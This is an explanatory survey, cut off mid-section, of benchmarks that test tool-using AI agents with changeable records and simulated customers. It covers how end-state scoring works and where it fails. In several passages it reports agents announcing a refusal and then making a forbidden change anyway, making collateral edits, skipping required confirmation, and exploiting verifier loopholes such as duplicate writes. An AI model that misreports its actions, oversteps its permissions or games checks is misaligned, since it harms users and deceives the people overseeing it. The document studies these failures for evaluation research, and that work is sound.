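# Testing tool-using AI agents with persistent state and simulated users, and what whole-run metrics show about their brittleness

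## What a tool-using agent is and how it used to be tested

A tool-using AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop. At each turn it either sends a message to a person or makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as looking up an order, changing a booking or sending an email. Researchers measure such agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. Since 2024, a family of benchmarks has placed the agent in a simulated environment with records it can change, written rules it must follow, and a customer played by a second language model. Researchers developed these benchmarks because they were dissatisfied with simpler tests.

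### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent to ask for her money back because her new kettle leaks. The agent asks for the order number, and the turn passes to her. Once she has given it, the agent makes a tool call, such as `get_order("4471")`, and the shop's software sends back a tool result: one kettle, £30, delivered twelve days ago, paid by card. The customer sees neither the call nor the result, and the agent still holds the turn, so it can make another call or write to her. It checks the result against the shop's rules, offers to refund £30 to the card and waits for her to agree. It then calls `issue_refund`, receives a confirmation and tells her the money is on its way. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same alternation in general terms: a message hands the turn to the other side, while a tool call returns something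 that only the caller sees, and the caller keeps the turn.

The first of those calls is a read call. It fetches information and leaves the records as they were. The refund is a write call, which changes the records, and a mistaken one can be hard to take back. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, puts read-only queries at the low-risk end of what agents do and writes, deployments and payments at the high-risk end, where extra checking or a human's confirmation should come first. The shop's rules are the policy: the written rules of the domain that the agent receives and must follow, for example that refunds go only to the original card and only after the customer agrees. (Machine-learning papers also use "policy" for a model's way of choosing its next action, which is a different thing.)

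A run is one complete attempt at a task, from a fresh copy of the records to the end of the conversation. The trajectory is the full ordered log of that run's messages, tool calls, tool results and changes to the records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, uses "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory. It also points out that an agent's score reflects both the model and the surrounding software that passes calls and results back and forth.

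### Tests of single function calls

Many tool-use tests from 2023 and early 2024 covered only one step of this loop. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built 73 working tools and paid annotators to write dialogues around them, keeping 314 dialogues with 753 tool calls. The model received the conversation so far and had to produce the next call. The testers' software ran that call on freshly reset databases and counted it as correct if it made the same queries or changes as the annotator's call and returned the same result. A separate measure scored how much the wording of the model's reply overlapped with the annotator's. GPT-4 got 60% of the calls right and GPT-3.5 got 47%. Li and colleagues list errors such as an invented function name, a date in the wrong format, or a company's name where the tool needed its stock code.

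The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which a group at UC Berkeley started in 2024, made it practical to run this kind of test on thousands of functions. A typical item has a request and a description of one or more functions; *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives `spotify.play(artist, duration)` as an example. The main method parses the model's call into a syntax tree and compares its parts with the expected ones, so testers don't need to run the call. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this comparison allows differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about types, so a number written as text fails. Some items require several functions, but in the single-turn categories no call needs the output of another.

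ToolBench came closer to testing the full loop. To build it, Qin, Liang and colleagues collected 16,464 real web services in *ToolLLM* (2023) and had ChatGPT write instructions that needed one or several of them. The model under test got the whole instruction at the start, then made a chain of calls and saw the result of each. Qin and colleagues could not specify a single correct path, since live services change and many chains can satisfy one instruction. Instead, they used ChatGPT as an early LLM judge (a language model that grades another's work against written criteria), and measured 87.1% agreement with human annotators on whether a run had passed. *StableToolBench* (2024) criticized this grading because a random draw could settle the result when the judge was unsure, and a task that the judge considered unsolvable counted as a pass whatever the model had done.

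Tests of single calls catch real faults, such as picking the wrong function, leaving out an argument, or making a call when none of the available functions fits. All other tool use depends on getting these calls right. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models excelled at single calls but still struggled with memory and long tasks. The leaderboard has since grown to include multi-turn conversations, web search and memory, and *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on the old expert-written items while failing the multi-turn ones.

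A correct call also doesn't guarantee that the agent completes the task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, note that an agent can make a valid call and still change the wrong customer's record, update a record before it has the required confirmation, or write a satisfactory reply but leave the records untouched. Early errors can also cause later ones. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave open-weight models chains of artificial arithmetic tools in which each call depended on the one before. In chains of six, a small Llama model made 57% of its calls correctly when the testers supplied a correct history before each call, and 18% when it worked from its own earlier results.

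The second figure can count correct calls as errors, because the testers compared every call with one fixed reference chain. After a model makes a mistake, it holds a number from which it can't get back to the reference value, so every later call is marked wrong even if it continues correctly from that number. When Noorain and colleagues rescored the same outputs to give credit for correct continuations, most but not all of the apparent damage after a first mistake disappeared. The three larger models made few or no mistakes on these tasks. I think the result is good evidence that accuracy on isolated calls can badly overstate accuracy on a chain, but weak evidence about how large the gap is for current agents.

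### Tests on recorded conversations

Task-oriented dialogue systems, which do things like book a table or a hotel room through conversation, are older than language-model agents and had their own standard test. That test, MultiWOZ, is a collection of 10,438 annotated conversations in seven domains. Researchers test a system by feeding it the recorded customer's lines one at a time. The system writes its own replies, but they don't affect the customer's next line, which always comes from the recording.

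*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how testing on recorded conversations can go wrong. In the recording, a customer wants Indian food, the original system asks about price, and she answers "Expensive would be great." A new system asks which part of town she prefers, which is just as sensible, but the recorded customer still answers "Expensive would be great." The rest of the conversation then makes less sense, even though the system did nothing wrong. One model reached the customer's goals in 85.4% of the recorded conversations and in 91.0% of conversations with a simulated customer who responded to what it wrote. Part of that gap may be because the simulated customer was easier to serve, since Cheng and colleagues trained the simulator on the same collection of conversations.

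A recorded conversation can test whether a system understands a request and gives a sensible next reply. Because the rest of the recording follows from someone else's choices, it cannot show whether the system's own questions would bring out missing facts or whether the system would recover from its own mistakes.

The call tests and the dialogue tests have much the same weaknesses. The information arrives all at once or on a fixed schedule. The model's actions don't change what it faces next, with ToolBench as the main exception. Each item is run and scored only once, so the score can't separate luck from skill. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark with changeable records and a simulated user, adds that the earlier agent tests had no domain rules to consult. The earlier tests were also much smaller in scale. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024),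 a benchmark built around a simulated phone assistant, reports an average of 2 turns and 0.78 tool calls per item on the Berkeley leaderboard of the time, compared with 29 turns and 4.5 calls in τ-bench.

### What a score can attach to

Final-answer scoring is based only on the last text the agent produces in a run. It works well for questions with known answers but poorly for a task like refunding a kettle, because the agent can write "your refund is on its way" whether or not the refund exists. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a booked flight, where success depends on whether the reservation is in the database.

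End-state scoring instead judges a run by whether the final records match the required ones, regardless of the order in which the agent looked things up. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves how the agent reached the end state out of the score. For example, if the agent refunds the right amount to the right card without waiting for the customer to agree, the final records still match.

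Catching that takes a trajectory-level metric, a score computed from the steps of one run or from several complete runs of the same task. With step scoring, a tester would see the missing confirmation. Repeating the task would also expose inconsistency that a single run can't show, such as the same agent handling the same kettle correctly on Monday and refusing the refund on Tuesday.

### Brittleness

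An agent is brittle if it can do a task but fails it on a rerun or after a change that should not matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the word for agents that fail when a database returns its columns in a different order. Their other examples of harmless changes include a new date format and a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A tool that times out is a real obstacle, and they measure it separately.

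The words "can do" distinguish brittleness from inability, which means failing every time. An average success rate mixes the two. Suppose one agent always succeeds on six out of ten tasks and always fails on the other four, while another succeeds in three out of five runs on every task. Both average 60%, but only the second is brittle on reruns. Rabanser and colleagues separate such cases with a measure they call outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, it equals (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Averaged over tasks, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04.

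In practice, whether an agent looks incapable or brittle depends on how many times testers run it. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five runs in a row, which would make it look incapable. A task that no agent ever passes may also be broken. Anthropic considers this the usual explanation when a strong model fails every one of many runs.

An agent may look up the customer before the order on one run and after it on the next, and both paths may be fine. Rabanser and colleagues count such differences against reliability because they make an agent harder to audit, but they allow users to drop this component where variety is welcome. Under the definition above, the differences are brittleness only if one of the paths leads to failure or breaks a rule. A failed rerun also does not by itself show that the agent is at fault, because when a language model plays the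 customer, the customer's words change from run to run too.

The table compares the early Berkeley tests with the main benchmarks that have changeable records. In AppWorld, an agent operates everyday apps by writing code. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends τ-bench with a telecom domain under dual control, where the simulated user can also call tools that change the shared world. τᶜ-Bench is the harder set of tasks that Keren and colleagues generated for the τ²-bench domains. Thinkingbox-Bench is the business benchmark from *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

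| Benchmark | Year | Domain | Who can change the state | Simulated user | How success is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, single-turn items | 2024 | General function calling | Nobody | No | Form and arguments of the call |
| AppWorld | 2024 | Everyday apps | Agent | No | End state, including unwanted changes |
| τ-bench | 2024 | Retail, airline | Agent | Yes | End state and required facts in messages; repeated runs |
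| ToolSandbox | 2024 | Phone assistant | Agent | Yes | Events that must or must not occur during the run |
| τ²-bench | 2025 | Retail, airline, telecom | Agent; also the user in telecom | Yes | Mainly end state |
| τᶜ-Bench | 2026 | Retail, airline, telecom | As in τ²-bench | Yes | End state |
| Thinkingbox-Bench | 2026 | Retail, travel, insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy | Agent | Yes | End state and side effects, with reply checks on 30 of 507 tasks; repeated runs |

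## Persistent state and scoring by the final records

Persistent state is the part of a test world that write calls can change, such as order statuses, bookings, balances and settings. Each change lasts for the rest of the run. Once the support agent has refunded the leaking kettle, every later lookup of that order shows the refund, and a second attempt to refund it may fail. τ-bench is a good example of how testers use such records, because its scoring rule is simple and complete tasks from it are public.

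### How τ-bench is built

Yao and colleagues invented two businesses, a shop and an airline. Each has databases, Python functions that serve as the agent's tools, a policy document and a list of tasks.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that write to the records | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
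| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

The agent receives the policy and a description of each tool, but it cannot open the databases. It learns what they hold only from the results of its calls. In the paper's notation, a call a_db takes the database from state s_db to a new state s′_db and returns an observation o_db:

(s_db, a_db) → (s′_db, o_db)

This step is deterministic, so the same call on the same records always has the same effect. Two runs of one task end differently only because the agent or the simulated customer wrote or did something different.

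The tools enforce only part of the policy. The exchange function returns an error if the order has not arrived, if the new item is out of stock, or if a gift card can't cover the price difference. Other rules exist only in the policy document. The number of free checked bags depends on a passenger's membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Basic economy passengers may not change their flights, but the flight-change tool doesn't check this either. An agent can therefore break one of these rules and still get an ordinary confirmation.

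Yao and colleagues tested how much the document mattered by removing it from the agent's instructions. In these 2024 tests, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail, where the rules are close to common sense, and from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain, where they are more arbitrary. Keren and colleagues report that a 2026 agent built on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 82% to 94% of tasks in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, depending on the domain and on which model played the customer.

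If each run didn't start with a fresh copy of the records, the first agent to return an item would leave the order marked "return requested", and the next agent to make the same correct call would get an error. The fresh copy also makes repeated runs of one task comparable, so Yao and colleagues could use them to measure consistency.

### A worked example

In one of the published tasks, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

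Under the shop's policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei has to choose. The bottle cost $54.04. Exchanging the bed and the chair would save her $41.64. The return saves more, and the task has one permitted write: a call to `return_delivered_order_items` for order #W2890441, listing the bottle (item 2366567022), with the refund going to her credit card. The agent must also state both amounts somewhere in its messages. The reward for the run is

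r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the permitted write would produce, and 0 otherwise. The other factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64", and 0 otherwise. The reward is the product of the two, so it is zero if either factor is zero.

Now suppose the agent closes with this message: "I've returned your water bottle, and $54.04 will go back to your card within a week. The exchange would have saved you $41.64." The message is polite, contains both figures and answers everything Mei asked. It would pass a text check even if the agent had never called the return tool, in which case her order is still marked "delivered" and no refund is coming. Applying the formula to several possible endings gives these results:

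| What the agent did | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the bottle and stated both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated both amounts and announced the return, but made no write call | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stated both amounts, then exchanged the bed and the chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returned the bottle but stated only the refund | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returned the bottle before Mei had agreed, and stated both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

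In the last row, the agent gets full marks even though it broke the policy, which requires it to get an explicit yes before it changes anything.

An agent's messages do not always match the records it leaves. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark with everyday tools such as a calendar, notes and email, 95.4% of failed runs had missing, incomplete or misdirected writes, often after the agent had produced plausible intermediate work. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested agents on simulated corporate IT support. In one task, the agent should stop because an advisory board has not yet approved a change. In 12 of 16 runs, an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B said it was refusing and made a forbidden change anyway. Anyone grading the conversation alone would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The other models tested mostly made their forbidden changes openly, so this mismatch may be peculiar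 to one family of models.

### What changeable records make testable

Persistent records let testers check whether the agent did things in a workable sequence. In another published τ-bench task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The GPT-4o agent submitted the keyboard exchange first, which changed the order's status to "exchange requested". The thermostat exchange then failed because the tool couldn't exchange items from a non-delivered order. The agent needed to exchange both items in one call. Each of its two calls was well formed and matched something the customer had asked for, so a test that looked at them separately could easily have passed both.

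Yusuf's task also includes an error that the agent can't undo, because none of the shop's seven write tools reverses an exchange request. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes a benchmark in which every write is irreversible in this sense, because no tool restores an earlier state. Khurdi points out that "irreversible" can also mean something else. An agent that deletes a record or sends a notification has no tool to undo it. If the agent instead makes a change without the board's required approval, it can reset the field afterwards, but it will still have acted without that approval.

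An agent may also take the right kind of action on the wrong item. One τ-bench customer wants a less bright desk lamp, preferably with an AC adapter. Only one lamp in stock fits, and the GPT-4o agent failed to find it among a dozen variants. The simulated customer accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking its features, so the error didn't show in the conversation. Keren and colleagues make such mistakes more likely in their harder tasks by adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.

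The remaining kind of error is collateral change, a change to the records that the task did not require. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent that was supposed to reassign certain support cases also reassigned 189 others. Checking only the intended cases would have missed this. Benchmarks differ in how they check the other records.

### How AppWorld handles different routes and extra changes

In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simplified versions of nine apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), which used the benchmark for training, AppWorld has 750 tasks built from 250 scenarios, and a typical solution takes about 50 lines of code and ten calls to the apps. Each scenario has its own set of tests, which check the changes to the database after the agent has finished. Comparing the agent's code with one reference solution would reject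 correct programs, because there are many ways to write them.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes the tests for one task, in which the agent has to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed, that no existing request was edited or deleted, and that each new request matches the amount its recipient owes. The agent can look up the coworkers in any order and send the requests one by one or in a loop, but it fails if it also deletes old requests.

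Such a test has two parts, which software engineers call the postcondition (what the task must bring about) and the frame condition (what it must leave alone). Abrich checked how well AppWorld's tests cover both by planting errors in correct solutions to 48 tasks from 16 templates. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, so they checked the postconditions well.

The frame conditions did not catch every duplicate write. Abrich repeated the last write call of each correct solution, for example by sending the same payment request twice. The repeat added writes to the database in five of the 16 templates, and the tests missed it in two of those. In one of the two, the dinner task, the tests matched requests to recipients without counting them, so they passed even when a coworker received the same request twice. Adding a line to each template that required the right number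 of new records fixed the problem without rejecting any correct solution.

Abrich chose these errors after reading the tests' source code, so the results show that the gap exists but not how often it matters. AppWorld's released agent runs suggest that the gap has had little effect on published scores. Of 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 sent the same request twice, and all 29 had failed anyway. However, those runs come from tasks outside the two affected templates. Developers also use AppWorld's tests as the reward when they train agents, and an agent that learned to send duplicate requests on the dinner task would not lose any reward.

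### Gaia2: records that change while the agent works

In τ-bench and AppWorld, the records change only when someone in the test calls a tool. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta on a platform for building test environments, criticizes τ-bench for pausing the world while the agent works, because an agent in a real job has to cope with events that arrive in the meantime. Gaia2, the benchmark built on that platform, has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Its clock runs while the agent is thinking, and scheduled events change the records without waiting for the agent. In one scenario, the agent uses a chat app to ask the user's mother for a password, and she replies by email while the agent is still searching the chat.

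Some scenarios have deadlines. The user might want the agent to message several colleagues about who is ordering a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) found that slow reasoning greatly reduced success on these scenarios. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting succeeded on 69.2% of scenarios that called for long chains of writes, but on none of the timed ones. When the testers stopped the clock while the model was thinking, its score on the timed scenarios rose to 34.4%. Newer and faster models may do much better than these 2025 ones. Even so, the comparison shows that a benchmark that pauses its world while the agent thinks misses failures caused by delay, and that some agents that look competent in such a benchmark would act too late outside it.

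Gaia2 scores an agent by comparing its write calls with a minimal set that human annotators prepared. Read calls don't affect the score. The agent can make independent writes in any order, but it can't, for example, forward a password before receiving it. It must also use each write tool exactly as often as the annotators did, so a duplicate payment request of the kind that got past AppWorld's tests would fail.

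### The case for scoring the end state

The main advantage of end-state scoring is that the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Two testers who compare the same pair of databases get the same answer, and an agent can't improve its score by sounding confident. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) uses a scoring program that compares the database before and after each run and never counts the agent's own report as evidence. The experimenters tested the program by planting known damage in every type of database and confirming that the program found it.

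An LLM judge, the obvious alternative, can be much too lenient. When Froger and colleagues compared automatic verdicts with human labels on 450 Gaia2 runs, a judge using only a language model had a precision of 0.53, so almost half of the runs it passed were failures. Their own checking program reached 0.99. It uses exact comparison for fields such as email addresses and record numbers, and uses a language model only for free text, such as the body of a message. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B, and a stronger judge would presumably have narrowed the gap.

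Comparing databases also takes little computing time and no human labor, which matters when testers want to run every task many times. People do most of the work earlier, when they write the tasks and work out the correct end states.

Finally, the score does not depend on wording or route. Scoring conversations against a reference transcript would require deciding which differences matter, whereas in a comparison of databases, any difference that leaves the records the same has no effect.

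### When a task has more than one right outcome

τ-bench's form of end-state scoring assumes that each task has a single correct outcome. If a task has two acceptable outcomes and the annotators recorded only one, an agent that reaches the other gets zero.

Yao and colleagues worked to prevent this. They wrote a customer's instructions, ran an agent on them, read the conversation and revised the wording until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved. Mei's wishes are oddly precise because of this process. A real customer might not know whether she'd rather have the refund or the exchange, but without a rule for choosing, the task would have no single correct final database. Some mistakes still got through, and other researchers later corrected dozens of the tasks.

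This requirement limits what the benchmark can cover. A request such as "find me a better flight" has many good answers, and τ-bench can include it only by adding preferences until one answer remains. Gaia2 has the same limitation and is stricter in one respect. It compares actions instead of end states, so an agent that sends the right text through the Messages app fails if the annotators used the Chats app.

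Testers can relax the assumption by writing separate tests for each task, as in AppWorld, and checking only what matters. But the tests can then miss collateral changes to any records they don't check. For example, Khurdi used a benchmark whose original checks for the task with the missing approval covered whether the agent had reopened an incident and whether it had moved the change to a new status. Three of the models he tested did damage in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of those runs, the agent altered something else, such as the description of the change or a note on the incident, and the original checks scored all 18 as successes.

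Comparing the whole database closes that gap. Abrich cites a study in which Sun corrupted the final records of correct runs in 110 harmful ways and reran the official scoring programs of three benchmarks. The programs caught 100 of the corruptions. The ten they missed were all collateral changes in ToolSandbox. The program for τ²-bench, which compares whole databases, missed none. However, comparing whole databases also counts harmless differences as errors unless testers list them in advance. For example, timestamps vary from run to run, so Khurdi's program skips the columns that hold them.

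A strict comparison of the final records fails some agents that did well, but loosening it passes some that did harm, and there seems to be no way to avoid this trade-off entirely. The strict version is probably better for a customer-service desk, where most requests have one proper resolution and a stray edit can hurt another customer, but it fits open-ended work less well.

The records can only be as trustworthy as the tools that write them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the descriptions of 34 write tools in four benchmarks with their code and confirmed seven defects. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the tool for adding mobile data is described as checking that the phone line is active, but the programmers had disabled the check, and the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this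 defect, but when Bellibatlu and colleagues built runs that did, the scoring program rewarded those runs.

MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records, is a more extreme case. Its tools return a success message for each write, but no record ever changes. This simplification was deliberate, and the paper describes it. The score therefore reflects whether the agent sent the right request. It can't reveal order-dependent or irreversible mistakes, because the agent's writes don't affect what it reads later.

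### When the right outcome hides the wrong conduct

The other assumption is that an agent has behaved properly if its final records are right. Yao and colleagues themselves doubt this, writing that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success and citing an unconfirmed return like the one in Mei's case. Mei would probably have agreed to the return, but the confirmation rule exists to catch the agent's misunderstandings, and an agent that skips confirmation will eventually act on one.

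*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations of this sort in τ²-bench runs that had earned the full reward. Agents did arithmetic themselves when the rules required the calculator tool, or wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. Many of these violations are minor. Later research on "corrupt success", which means runs that pass although the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user, covers more serious ones.

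An agent can also reach the correct result by luck, for example by refunding an order without checking the delivery date when the order happens to qualify. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) therefore scores separately whether the agent reached the goal, whether it followed the required process and whether it had observed enough to justify the result. It reports a full success only when every condition that applies to the task holds. An agent that does nothing can also match the correct final database, because when a request should be refused, that database is often the same as the starting one. Abrich notes that an earlier audit by Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench scored empty responses as successes on some tasks.

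Some of an agent's conduct consists only of what it says, so the final records don't capture it. τ-bench's r_output covers a little of this, but it only checks for required strings and cannot detect a false or improper statement next to them. Li and colleagues added reply checks to Thinkingbox-Bench, including one that the agent does not reveal a hotel's confidential classification, which comparing databases could not verify.

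Mistakes that the agent repairs also don't appear in the end state. *ARE* gives the example of an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. The final calendar is the same as if the agent had been right the first time, and only a record of the individual writes shows the difference. This hardly matters for a calendar entry, but if the agent sent money to the wrong account and then recovered it, the customer would be without the money in the meantime, and the recovery might depend on the recipient not having spent it.

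## What a simulated user adds to the test

In τ-bench and its successors, a second language model plays the customer. The shop's database doesn't contain the customer's wishes, so the support agent has to learn its task from the customer while carrying it out. The second model also makes every run less predictable.

### How testers build a simulated user

Before a run, the testers give the second model an instruction that the agent never sees. It sets out who the customer is, what she wants, what she would settle for and how she talks. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 for this role in τ-bench, and they describe each of its turns in the same notation as a database call:

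(s_user, a_user) → (s′_user, o_user)

Here s_user is the instruction plus the conversation so far, a_user is the agent's latest message, and o_user is the customer's reply. Unlike the result of a database call, the reply is random, because the model playing the customer samples its words on each run. The wording of Mei Davis's requests therefore changes from run to run, even though her instruction stays the same.

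The simulated customer sees only the agent's messages, not its tool calls or their results, so, like a real customer, she can't check whether the refund the agent promised exists. When she has what she came for, the model playing her writes a stop marker, which ends the run and starts the scoring.

For τ²-bench, Barres and Dong divided the instruction into the reason for the call, the facts the customer knows, the facts the customer doesn't know, and directions for particular situations. In one retail task, Ivan Hernandez asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. He knows his name, user ID, city and postcode. He doesn't know whether the order has shipped or what the shop's rules are, and he has forgotten his email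 address.

For every customer it plays, the model must give facts only when the agent asks for them, put them in its own words, and never invent anything that the instruction leaves out. Besides the stop marker, it has one marker to show that it has been transferred to a human and another to show that the conversation has gone beyond what the instruction covers.

### Abilities that a complete prompt leaves untested

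If the testers gave the agent Ivan's whole instruction at the start, it would still have to look up the order and apply the shop's rules, but it wouldn't have to ask him anything. With Ivan in the conversation, the agent must first identify him. The shop's policy requires it to identify every customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer offers a user ID. An agent that asks only for Ivan's email address can't identify him, so it has to work out what else it could use and ask for that.

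What the agent says also affects what the customer asks for next. The shop refunds a cancelled order to the original payment method. If Ivan paid by credit card and the agent wrongly promises him a gift card, he will agree to a cancellation he would otherwise have refused. Yao and colleagues found failures like this in GPT-4o's runs, where wrong information from the agent led the customer away from the intended request. A recorded customer would have given the same answer whatever the agent said.

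A simulated customer can also give or withhold the explicit yes that the policy requires before any write call, or correct a detail, whereas a complete prompt has nobody in it to do so. But the customer may agree without understanding the consequences. Yusuf Rossi agreed to exchange his keyboard on its own because he didn't know that the shop would then refuse to exchange his thermostat. Yao and colleagues count this as a limitation of the simulated user, but they also point out that real customers don't know a company's rules either, so an agent should be able to cope.

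Testers could check refusals by putting a forbidden request in the prompt, but a simulated user lets them also test what happens after the refusal. In one airline task, a passenger wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent has to say no and then offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. Other simulated customers, like Ivan, have a fallback request that they mention only after the agent has turned down the first.

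Finally, a customer can make a second request after the agent has dealt with the first, so the agent can't plan for both at once and has to keep track of what it has already learned and done. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs in which GPT-4o was at fault, and in 19% it had completed only part of a compound request. One customer wanted a wrong address corrected on all orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

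### Users who can act: the design of τ²-bench

In τ-bench, customers can only talk. That suits a shop, but someone who calls technical support usually has to do part of the work, such as restarting a device the agent can't control. The telecom domain in τ²-bench covers this case with dual control, meaning that the user has tools too.

Barres and Dong describe dual control as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of several players acting on one world. It is decentralized because neither player controls all the actions, partially observable because neither sees the whole state, and Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

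The state consists of the company's customer records, the condition of the user's phone, and a log of everything that has happened. On each turn, the agent or the simulated user either calls a tool or sends a message. A tool call may change the records or the phone, and only the caller sees its result. A message goes to the other party and changes only the log. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state. The records and the phone are connected, so when the agent enables roaming on the user's line, the user's phone can start to roam.

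The company's records cover four customers, nine phone lines and five plans. The agent has 13 tools for these records, and the user has 30 for the phone, half of which change the phone's state. A user with that many tools could fix the phone without the agent, which would defeat the purpose of the test. The instructions therefore allow the user to call a tool only when the agent asks for it, and only one at a time. The phone tools return what a person would see on a screen, such as "No Signal", instead of technical data.

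In one published run, the simulated user, John Smith, has had no phone service for hours. The agent finds his account and asks him to check the connection. John's tool reports that airplane mode is on, the SIM card is invalid and there is no signal. He tells the agent about airplane mode and the missing signal but not about the SIM card. The agent has him turn off airplane mode, which doesn't restore the signal, and only then asks about the SIM card and tells him to reseat it. In a companion run without a user, the agent read the full status report itself instead of relying on what John passed on.

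### Building tasks from parts

Instead of writing the telecom tasks by hand, Barres and Dong generated them with a program that combines small faults. Each fault comes with three kinds of function:

| Kind of function | What it does | In John Smith's task |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Creates the fault | Turn airplane mode on; unseat the SIM card |
| Solution | Repairs the fault, using tools that the agent or user has | Toggle airplane mode; reseat the SIM card |
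| Assertion | Checks the final state | The phone's service status is "connected" |

Faults that can't occur together belong to the same group. The program takes at most one fault from each of 15 groups and combines their functions. It then checks that the assertions hold after all the solution functions have run, and that the problem isn't solved before the last one runs. Every task therefore has at least one working solution, and the testers can make a task harder by adding faults. The method produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and Dong selected 114 with two to nine faults each.

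Barres and Dong score telecom runs using only these assertions rather than comparing whole databases. An agent can therefore pass by several routes, as in AppWorld, but it can also pass after making an unnecessary change that no assertion covers.

### What guiding a user cost in 2025

Barres and Dong wanted to know whether agents failed these tasks because they couldn't work out the repair or because they couldn't get the user to carry it out. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini under three conditions, with GPT-4.1 playing the user and four runs of each task.

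| Condition | Who operates the phone | What the agent knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The user, at the agent's request | The policy |
| No user | The agent | The policy, and a ticket with the problem and the criterion for success |
| Oracle plan | The user, at the agent's request | The policy, and the full list of calls that solves the task |

GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower in the default condition than without a user, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Both models did better with the oracle plan than in the default condition, and o4-mini gained more from it, so working out the repair was also part of the difficulty. A more detailed policy, with step-by-step procedures for each type of problem, slightly helped both models in the default and no-user conditions but made them worse when they already had the oracle plan. Barres and Dong suggest that the two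 sets of directions confused the models.

These figures are from early 2025, when GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks by default. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a spoken version of the benchmark, reports 90% for GPT-5 in text, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Having to guide this particular user through these particular repairs now barely lowers the best models' success rate, since an agent at 99.3% could gain less than one percentage point from having all the tools itself.

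The faults and the required repairs in the ablation are the same with and without a user, so the drop can't come from harder technical problems. But removing the user changes several other things. The agent no longer has to ask what is wrong, because the ticket describes the problem, and it is told from the start what counts as success. It gets complete tool results instead of a customer's summary. Barres and Dong also reworded the policy, so that "ask the user to" became an instruction to perform the action. Removing the simulated user also removes its mistakes, which can ruin a run, but Barres and Dong found such mistakes in only 6% of a sample of telecom conversations, too few to explain a drop of 18 points.

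The drop therefore reflects the combined effect of working through this simulated user, and doesn't show how much came from asking poor questions, giving unclear instructions or relying on incomplete reports. A condition in which the agent interviewed the user but operated the phone itself would have separated the effect of having to get information from the user from that of shared control.

### Longer tasks and different personas

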